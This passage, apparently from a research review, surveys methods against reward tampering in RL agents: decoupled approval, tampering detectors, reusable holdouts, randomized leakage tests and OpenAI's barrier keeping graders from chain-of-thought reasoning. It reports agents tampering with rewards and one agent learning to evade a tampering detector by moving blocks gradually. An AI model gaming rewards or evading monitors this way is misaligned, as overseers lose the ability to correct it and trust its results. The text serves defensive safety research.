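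To prove this more generally, Uesato and colleagues assume that the reading is $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. Here $\delta(s,k)$ is the overseer's true approval of the query, and $c_{s'}$ is a corruption that depends on the situation $s'$ after the agent acts but not on the query. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

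The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the change to the agent's parameters $\theta$ that makes $k$ more likely. Its average over queries drawn from the policy is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The corruption term therefore drops out of the average update, which is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval (Proposition 7). Individual updates can still be wrong. In the table, a query about tampering sometimes returns 10 while a query about the honest action returns 1, so the agent may need many samples before the errors cancel out.

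A version for Q-learning has a similar guarantee (Proposition 10). The difference between the agent's estimates for any two actions converges to the true difference in approval, so the agent ranks the actions correctly even if all its estimates are too high. Without a correction for asking about some actions more often than others, this version can settle on tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested both versions in the apple task, where small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10.

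| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trusted agent given true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

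With policy gradients, the method that Proposition 7 covers, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. Each figure averages only two runs, but tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs for every method except ordinary RL. The results are encouraging because decoupling worked even though the researchers do not think the simulated world strictly meets the assumption behind their proofs.

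The assumption fails when an action raises the reading specifically for queries about itself. Uesato and colleagues call this a self-aggrandizing action. An overseer who learns from results makes successful hacks self-aggrandizing. In the earlier example of repeated updates, each trial of the hack raised approval for the hack alone, and independent draws can't cancel an increase that applies to only one query.

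Even without tampering, the theorem guarantees only that training follows what the overseer actually approves of. If the overseer has come to approve of a hack because of past results, decoupled approval will teach the agent that hack.

Decoupling helps keep outcomes out of approval. When the queried action differs from the one taken, the overseer can't see the queried action's result, because the agent never carried it out. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more certain, because the two actions match more often. If the agent chooses one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, they match in 82 per cent of cases. When they differ, the overseer has to imagine what would have followed from the queried action, which Uesato and colleagues expect to make approval harder to give.

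### Checking outcomes without training on them

Developers can also use outcomes only to decide whether to stop training, investigate a problem or release an agent. An experiment by Uesato and colleagues suggests why it helps to keep such checks separate from training. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to recognize tampering. When they tested it on an ordinary RL agent it had not been trained on, it detected every episode with tampering.

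They then used the detector during training, penalising the agent when tampering seemed likely and ending the episode when the estimated probability exceeded one half. The new agent still tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the cutoff. It had learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. When the researchers applied the same penalty to an agent that received the true rewards, tampering fell from 6 to 2 per cent. The penalty reduced accidental tampering but failed when the agent could gain by getting around it.

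Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, and combining penalties with training methods that remove the incentive to tamper. For approval training, an audit could compare the approval given to a random sample of actions with their later results, without showing the comparison to anyone who sets approval.

An audit still affects approval if developers revise the approval signal after an agent fails. Suppose a training process always produces agents that hack, and the audit catches 90 per cent of them. If a team keeps training new agents until one passes, there is a 65 per cent chance that a hacking agent will pass within ten attempts. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this chance, but the team may then have to abandon an expensive project. It also has to ignore any useful method that an agent discovers by accident. An audit catches hacks only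 if its measure of success is harder to fool than the overseer.

### Limiting how often anyone consults the results

Even a good test can become less reliable if a team keeps checking the same outcomes. Data analysts have this problem with holdout sets, the data they keep back to check a model's accuracy. If they use each result to choose the next model, their models gradually adapt to chance patterns in the holdout set that won't recur in new data.

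*Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) treats each check as a question about an average, such as the share of cases a model gets right. It gives formulas for how much data an analyst needs to answer $m$ questions within a tolerance $\tau$. The table uses these formulas to compare 10,000 questions with 100 at the same tolerance.

| How the analyst asks | Data needed grows with | Increase from 100 to 10,000 questions |
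|---|---|---|
| Chooses every question in advance | $\log m$ | 2 times |
| Uses fresh data for each question | $m$ | 100 times |
| Reuses data, with random noise added to each answer | $\sqrt{m}\,(\log m)^{3/2}$ | 28 times |
| Reuses data with a more elaborate, very slow algorithm | $(\log m)^{3/2}$ | 2.8 times |

Noise helps because it limits how much the analyst can learn about any single record. Dwork and colleagues use a standard from privacy research called differential privacy. A procedure $\mathcal{M}$ meets the standard if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set of possible answers $O$,

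$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(S') \in O]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, changing one record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 5 per cent. If such a procedure uses $n$ records to choose a question, the probability that the average in those records differs from the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $6e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this limit is 49 per cent with 1,000 records, which is a weak guarantee, but less than one in ten billion with 10,000.

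Their reusable holdout is a practical application. Analysts work freely with a training set, but a program controls access to the holdout set. When an analyst submits a finding, the program checks whether the training set gave nearly the right answer. If it did, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. Otherwise, it returns an estimate of the true value. With a holdout set of size $n$, the number of questions can grow exponentially with $n$, as long as no more than roughly $n^2$ findings fail the check. *The Generic Holdout*, however, says that the method allows only quadratically many questions.

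The team choosing among 16 rubrics could use a reusable holdout by keeping back a set of tasks and asking the program for each agent's success rate on them. This would protect the team from choosing a rubric by luck, even after repeated use of the same tasks, but not from choosing one that favours trivial tests. That rubric's agent does pass its own tests on new tasks, so the program would correctly report a high success rate.

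The guarantee also assumes that the records are independent samples from a source that doesn't change, which would be false if customers reacted to earlier agents. And it covers only what the program reveals. If a developer reads the failed attempts, the limits on the program's answers give little protection. To keep the guarantee, the team needs more test tasks and must accept less precise answers and less freedom to investigate failures.

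### Testing for leakage

Developers can check whether a safeguard works by measuring how much approval responds to outcomes. One proposal is a randomized test:

1. Choose a set of actions that nobody has carried out yet, and pair each with a report about a similar action in the past.
2. Decide at random whether the report says that the past action succeeded or failed, and keep everything else the same.
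3. Ask overseers to rate the new action.
4. Subtract the average rating after reported failures from the average rating after reported successes.

A difference clearly above zero means that past results influence approval, though it doesn't reveal whether they carry useful lessons or hacks.

Psychologists have run a similar test in experiments on outcome bias, where people rated a surgical decision after learning its outcome. Here the report concerns an earlier action than the one being rated, so the test measures what overseers carry over to their next judgement. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, each group needs about 400 ratings for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a point. Overseers who take part should not give real approval until someone has told them which reports were false.

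A similar test could cover approval models and the people around them. Developers could pick two equally good ways of doing something harmless, such as naming a file, and change the recorded results so that one appears to succeed more often. If the next approval signal favours that option, results are reaching it somehow. The leak might run through training labels, the rating handbook or someone who read the log. The test could detect leaks through routes that nobody had thought of, but it would not identify the route.

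Another option is to change a fact that predicts the outcome but should not affect the judgement. Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationality in loan applications to test the agent's decisions. Making the same switch in the summaries given to the overseer would show whether approval of an otherwise identical summary depends on the applicant's nationality. This kind of test clearly shows whether one clue affects approval, but someone has to suspect that clue first.

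### A barrier between graders and written reasoning

AI companies have some experience keeping one kind of information from the systems that assign reward. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and developers monitor it for misbehaviour. If graders could see this reasoning and reward or penalize it, training might teach models to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what they do. OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines of 29 September 2026 say that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

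OpenAI had already failed to maintain this barrier. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reposts an announcement in which the company disclosed "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading" that affected released models. OpenAI said it had fixed the affected reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the external safety research group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence and mostly agreed with its analysis, though the reviewer had discussed the work with OpenAI staff. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on written reasoning would make that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

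Hiding outcomes from overseers would probably be harder than hiding written reasoning from graders. The reasoning is usually a separate block of text that software can remove before grading, and that barrier still failed. Outcomes are scattered across test results, later screens and overseers' memories.

The barrier also doesn't keep all outcome information out of approval. The same guidelines advise developers to tune graders to penalize models for exploiting test environments. Developers who follow this advice use earlier agents' behavior to change later agents' rewards, which is a form of patching.

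Some of the surrounding practices could still help with outcomes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the guidelines call for systems for training that make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that developers can undo its effects. A similar record for outcomes would list every approval model, rubric and handbook entry that a set of results had influenced. If the results turned out to come from a hack, developers could retrain the models and rewrite the rubrics and entries.

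OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also evaluates how easily monitors can detect problems in a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. It says its newer safety requirements, including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, slow its releases. The equivalent for approval would be to repeat the randomized leakage test after every round, which would take about 800 ratings each time under the assumptions above.
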